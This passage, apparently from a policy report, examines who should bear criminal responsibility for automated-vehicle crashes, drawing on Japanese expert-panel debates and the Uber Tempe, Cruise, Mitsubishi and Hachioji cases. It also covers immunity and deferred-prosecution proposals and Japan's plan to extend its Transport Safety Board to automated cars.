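Suppose a developer releases its program for automated taxis in January 2027, after reasonable checks suggest that people rarely cross a certain road on foot. In June a supermarket opens there, and the taxis start recording people running across the road every evening. In September a taxi kills one of them. On Imai's account, the engineers who wrote the program would usually have a good defence, but someone who had seen the records and left the program unchanged might be guilty of failing to act. The managers who monitor the fleet may therefore be at more risk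 of prosecution than the engineers.

Imai also thought that a court should hesitate to find that someone who had spent money on preventing harm could have foreseen it. Kozuka was less confident that theory would decide the matter. He expected courts to adapt their usual approach to negligence when the alleged carelessness was in the programming.

In the most relevant Japanese precedent, a wheel came off a Mitsubishi lorry in 2002 and killed a woman who was walking with her children. The hub that broke should have lasted as long as the vehicle, but many others had already failed, and the company had concealed the failures instead of ordering a recall. It blamed poor maintenance. Takahashi told the panel that the Supreme Court inferred a design weakness from the earlier failures and would not let the manufacturer benefit from not having tested the hub's strength. In 2012 the court upheld the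 convictions of two managers responsible for quality. Under the same reasoning, a court would probably show little leniency to a developer that never simulated an obvious hazard.

Software can fail in less predictable ways. *The Machine Record*'s "A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial" describes a bus that hit a tree in Hachioji, Tokyo, in August 2025, slightly injuring three passengers. The bus had read a target position from 22 seconds earlier and swerved sharply left to return to it. It was travelling at about 20 km/h, too slowly for the safeguard against sharp steering to work, and the collision-avoidance function did not activate either. The city government traced the flaw to the system's development.

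If someone had died, prosecutors would have needed to find an engineer who could have foreseen that mistake. There might have been no such engineer, based on Goto's argument about hidden errors. Now that the cause is public, anyone who knowingly ran the same software without correcting it would have a much weaker defence.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-known prosecution over a death involving automated driving led to the conviction of the person in the driving seat. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was behind the wheel.

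The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. A car at that speed needs about 37 metres to stop with hard braking and a half-second reaction time. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

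The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and cut the crew from two people to one.

Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it, but the NTSB found that the phone had distracted her and that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

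In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", but there was a legal reason to treat her differently from Uber's engineers. Her job was to watch the road and a camera had filmed her looking away, whereas many people at Uber had made mistakes over several months. The engineers could also say that they had relied on her to catch the software's errors. Engineers could not say this about a Level 4 taxi with nobody on board, so a prosecutor would have to examine their decisions. A Japanese court could well decide that engineers should foresee that people will cross a road away from a crossing.

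### Immunity in exchange for information

Investigators need to know why a company chose a one-second delay, but an engineer who may face trial has good reason not to tell them. Suda, a member of the Japanese panel, therefore suggested something like a plea bargain for people who testify truthfully. He also wanted companies not to be held responsible if they designed their product under the rules and obtained approval, except in malicious or deliberate cases.

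Inadani stressed that he had never proposed immunity for individuals. He wanted deferred prosecution agreements for companies, in which the authorities hold back a case while the company keeps certain promises. The company would have to disclose what it knew, compensate victims, pay a fine, reform itself and accept an outside monitor. He considered this a demanding sanction, and preferred to put it in administrative law because the public sees criminal punishment as moral condemnation. Using administrative law would also avoid the practical problem that prosecutors have no professional negligence case against a company to defer.

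Tamamoto said the Justice Ministry saw difficulties with both ideas. If accident investigators promised not to share their material, the police could still seize it. Parliament could forbid such seizures, but that would hamper prosecutions and be hard to justify to victims. Witnesses already have some protection, because their statements to accident investigators can become evidence at a trial only if they meet strict conditions.

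Japan has allowed a limited form of bargaining since 2018. Suspects in certain financial, drug and firearms cases can receive lenient treatment for helping to prove somebody else's crime. According to a document that Tamamoto cited, prosecutors had used it three times by then. Legislators excluded crimes against life and the person. They also rejected deals for suspects who confess to their own crimes, partly because a suspect who denied everything and then negotiated could do better than one who confessed immediately.

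The ministry's most convincing objection was that a deal would come too late in the investigation to give people much reason to speak openly in the first days. Prosecutors need enough evidence to bring a case before they can agree to defer it, in case the company breaks its promises. They are also poorly placed to check whether a company has improved its software.

Yoshikai thought innocent companies already had a good reason to cooperate, because showing that they had designed and built the car properly would make prosecution impossible. This is true of a company confident in its work, but one that suspects it made a mistake has more to lose by cooperating, and may also have the most useful information.

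Takahashi opposed any immunity. He said Japan has none for medicine, aviation, space or nuclear power, and that road accidents are far more common than accidents in space or medicine. Until late 2008, relatives of people killed might not learn the date of the trial, and in prominent cases they had to win a lottery to enter the public gallery. Campaigners collected more than 557,000 signatures to change this, and victims can now take part in criminal trials. Takahashi feared that immunity would take this right away.

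The comparison with other industries is fair. He also suggested, as a personal view, that immunity might breach the constitutional right of access to the courts. That argument is weaker, because prosecutors can already prevent a trial by not bringing charges. He was more persuasive about the Mitsubishi case. The managers did not intend to kill anybody, and Takahashi did not think the offence necessarily involved gross negligence. A law that excluded only intentional or grossly negligent conduct might therefore have protected them.

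He also told manufacturers that prosecutions over technology were extremely rare. He suspected that the manufacturers' real fear was recall costs and shareholder lawsuits. If so, immunity would do little to encourage them. He would accept a deal that gave an engineer leniency for exposing a more senior culprit. He also wanted a law that punished both the responsible manager and the company.

The panel did not recommend immunity. Transport Ministry slides from November 2025 list the Justice Ministry as studying how criminal responsibility should work.

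### What happened when Cruise misled regulators

The Cruise crash of October 2023 led to a deferred prosecution. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her when it tried to pull over with her underneath. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, staff played a video, sometimes over a poor connection, without pointing out what the car had done after the first impact.

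The company paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Under a three-year agreement with federal prosecutors, it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and promised to cooperate and improve its compliance programme. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company kept its promises.

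The agreement gives Inadani some support because it produced an admission and enforceable promises without a trial. But it took more than 13 months, which fits the Justice Ministry's warning about timing. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month, which soon left little to reform. The agreement also concerned the false report, not the woman's injuries.

Punishing false reports may be a better way to get information than offering immunity, because false reporting is much easier to prove than careless design and investigators don't have to bargain. Britain's 2024 Act takes this approach, and includes a more serious offence for when false or withheld safety information leads to a death or serious injury. This does not solve the problem of an engineer who refuses to answer.

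### The bereaved families' position

Matsunaga, vice president of Ai no Kai, an association of families bereaved by traffic crimes, addressed the panel in April 2024. His wife and daughter had died five years earlier when an elderly driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. He called automated driving a "star of hope" for older people in rural areas, who may live an hour's walk from the nearest shop and cannot manage without a car. He asked for safer roads, separate lanes for automated cars during the transition, and external airbags on vehicles.

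Matsunaga argued that people drive automated cars indirectly, because people write the programs. He said the public would not accept engineers going unpunished for building a car that ignored traffic rules, and would not trust the cars. But he said nobody should be held criminally responsible for a death if the program had faithfully followed the Road Traffic Act.

This would give engineers a written standard to work to. Takahashi, who supported the idea, called the Act a detailed statement of what drivers must do to avoid accidents, but said it would be hard to program. For example, the Act requires drivers to approach a crossing slowly enough to stop unless there is clearly nobody about to use it. He showed the panel a crossing where a hedge and wall hid all but the front wheels of a pushchair.

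At some junctions without signals, whether a driver must slow down depends on whether their road is "clearly wider" than the other. Courts have disagreed about whether this means 1.5 times as wide or twice as wide, and Takahashi measured a junction where the ratio was 1.6. He suggested marking one road as having priority at every such junction with poor visibility.

The hardest rule is Article 70, which requires drivers to travel at a speed and in a way that does not endanger others. Prosecutors can use it when no specific rule applies, and Takahashi admitted that he did not know how to turn it into a program. If obeying traffic law includes obeying Article 70, the families' test is almost as uncertain as the ordinary law of negligence. If it does not, the test could excuse too much. For example, Uber's car was travelling at about the speed limit when its software failed to allow for a pedestrian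 away from a crossing. Takahashi said that a program must allow for children breaking the rules, and recalled running in front of a car as a small boy because he thought he was faster.

### Other ways to decide whom to punish

Rules that the French government issued in 2021 protect the driver from prosecution for what an automated driving system does while it is properly in control. If the car kills or injures someone during that time, the rules allow prosecutors to charge the manufacturer, or its representative in the European Union, with unintentional killing or injury, but prosecutors still have to prove fault.

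French law makes it easier to convict a company than an engineer. A person who indirectly caused a death is usually guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed others to a serious danger that they could not have been unaware of, but ordinary carelessness is enough to convict a company. For the basic offence, an individual faces prison and a fine of up to €75,000, while a company faces a fine of up to €375,000. A large carmaker could easily pay that, but a conviction would also damage its reputation. The rule names the manufacturer and not the developer, so the company that wrote the software may face less risk than the one that installed it.

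The International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences (IATSS), a Japanese research foundation that Honda's founders helped create, published guidelines for Level 4 cars in March 2026. Imai led the project and Hatano took part. IATSS proposes judging developers, manufacturers, sellers and operators by the Hand formula, a test from American civil law. The formula treats someone as negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

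Suppose a fault has a 50% chance of killing one person during a car's years on sale, and the loss from a death is ¥100 million, so the expected loss is ¥50 million. A company would be negligent if it refused to run a ¥30 million test to find the fault, but not if the test cost ¥80 million. Matsunaga's association would be very unlikely to accept the second result. IATSS also says that people escape blame if they made "every possible effort", which could require the ¥80 million test, so its two descriptions of the standard do not match.

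The guidelines also cover dilemmas in which a death is unavoidable. The car should normally choose the course that kills fewer people, and those who programmed it that way should not be punished. A person who created the danger, such as someone crossing against a red light, receives less protection than a bystander on the pavement. IATSS says that the car must ignore characteristics unrelated to the risk, including age. Applied literally, this rule could treat a five-year-old who runs into the road like an adult who deliberately takes a risk, which conflicts with Takahashi's view that children need special protection.

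IATSS wants victims to be compensated whether or not anyone committed a crime. It accepts that its guidelines do not bind the courts. The guidelines may still influence a judge who needs evidence of good industry practice, but victims' lawyers have a reason to question them because Honda helped write them.

In South Korea, Kim Jong-gap's proposed law would judge each party by whether it had done its own job. Manufacturers would have to explain their system's limits and fix defects quickly, safety managers would have to check the vehicle, and workshops would have to keep the sensors in order. Kim told the August 2026 seminar that a death should not by itself decide criminal responsibility, according to Seol.

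Kim's proposal, which is not yet a bill, is similar to ordinary negligence, but people would know more about their duties in advance, which is much of what JAMA wanted in Japan. Its weakness is that a company might complete every listed task and still build a dangerous car. In the Tempe crash, the duty to watch the road was the simplest to write down and its breach the easiest to prove, so Kim's approach might also have led prosecutors to pursue Vasquez first.

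Keiichi Ito argues that the state should be responsible for accidents in automated driving, according to a summary of his work in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026). He starts from a German doctrine that society may accept a dangerous activity because it is useful. Ito argues that everyone benefits from cars, but drivers have borne almost all the blame when the accepted danger causes harm, which is indefensible once the driver's judgement plays no part. He would treat these accidents as legally justified and make the authorities that approve and supervise the technology liable. Manufacturers would contribute to the cost, as in schemes for nuclear damage.

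Ito's argument is strongest for deaths that happen even though everyone has done their job. His justification would need an exception for companies that hide faults, as Mitsubishi did, or it would protect them too. Making public authorities pay is also different from punishing an official, which Japanese courts have occasionally done. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a former health ministry official who had failed to stop the use of blood products contaminated with HIV.

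### Investigating to prevent the next crash

Criminal investigators try to establish whether a particular person is guilty and can stop once they conclude that the person is not, while accident investigators look for everything that contributed to the crash, whether or not it was a crime. Crashes caused by ordinary drivers rarely need an accident investigation, but when automated cars share software, a single finding about that software can prevent the same crash in thousands of them.

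In April 2026 an automated bus run by the village of Yahiko, in Niigata, mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians after the operator had switched to manual driving. A prosecutor might look only at the operator, but a draft review in November also criticised poor risk assessment, insufficient training, an unclear division of work with the contractor and a culture that put results ahead of safety, according to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*. The reviewers were critical even though the village had appointed them, but a company investigating itself may be gentler.

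Countries organise independent investigation differently. Japan's transport ministry compared several countries' approaches in its plan for investigating automated-car crashes, *運輸安全委員会における自動運転車に係る事故調査体制案について*. In the United States, the NTSB chooses road crashes that raise national safety questions or involve new technology, and can demand data from manufacturers and their suppliers. Under Britain's 2024 Act, inspectors can enter premises and require people to provide information. In Germany, a long-running research project sends teams to injury crashes in selected areas, whether or not the cars were automated, and reconstructs the crashes on computers.

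Takahashi wanted a body of at least nine experts to investigate accidents. If they could not agree unanimously on a scientific finding, they would have to publish both opinions, because a majority vote cannot make something true. They would also have to keep the evidence. He recalled a case in which prosecutors charged the doctor after a chopstick pierced a child's brain. Most of the brain tissue had been thrown away, so nobody could later check the disputed cause of death. Judges would respect the experts' account of how an accident happened but decide for themselves whether anyone was negligent.

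### Japan's plan for its Transport Safety Board

Japan's Transport Safety Board investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains and ships but not cars. The ministry's plan would add automated cars at Level 3 and above. The board would investigate a Level 3 crash only if the system was driving at the time of the impact or until just before it.

| Event | Who would examine it |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury | The Board |
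| A crash that could have caused one, such as a rollover or fire | The Board |
| A violation of a kind that often leads to deaths, such as speeding or running a red light, even without a crash | The Board |
| A lesser event that suggests the car may not meet safety standards | The ministry, through the recall system |
| Other minor crashes and near misses | The ministry and other bodies, which would collect and analyse the data |

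Investigating the incidents in the third row is ambitious, because the ministry found no country in its survey that investigated such incidents on the road. The Board had 182 staff in 2024 for all its work, and a fleet whose software often entered junctions just after the light changed could produce more cases than they could handle. Members of the ministry's working group asked for a careful and objective definition of these incidents.

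*事故調査の対象とする自動運転レベルについて*, another ministry paper, suggested investigating Level 4 crashes first and considering Level 3 from about 2030. Most crashes of Level 3 cars probably happen while a person is driving, but investigators would often have to travel to the car and read its driving record to establish that. Waiting would save the Board time, but it would leave out crashes during a handover between car and driver, where independent findings could be especially valuable.

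The Board would also need help from foreign companies. The ministry proposed contacting them through their Japanese partners or importers, and making cooperation a condition when it sets the limits within which a system may operate. If a company refused, the Board could recommend that the minister use existing powers to demand reports or inspect premises. One member of the working group wanted to go further and revoke the vehicle approval of any company that broke its promise to cooperate.

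The plan would let the Board examine road authorities and police traffic control as well as companies. The Board could find it harder to establish its independence when the fault lies in a vehicle approval, because it belongs to the ministry that approves vehicles. The NTSB, by contrast, is separate from the US transport department, and its Tempe report criticised public authorities as well as Uber.

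None of this would stop a criminal investigation. The Board and the National Police Agency already have an agreement on preserving accident scenes and working in parallel. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Hauptstadtpolizei richtet eigene Einheit für autonome Fahrzeuge ein*, reported that Tokyo's police will set up a unit for automated-vehicle accidents in spring 2027. An engineer may therefore have to explain the same design decision to the Board, which wants to prevent further crashes, and to the police, who may recommend charges.

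In July 2026 the *Saitama Shimbun* reported that the government would give the Board its new role through a bill in the autumn session of parliament. By December, according to ITHome, the government planned to use the session that opens in January 2027 instead. The Board is still learning how to do the work through a study it announced in March 2026, which would include interviews with manufacturers, operators and foreign investigators and produce a draft manual. The contract for the study runs until 25 December.
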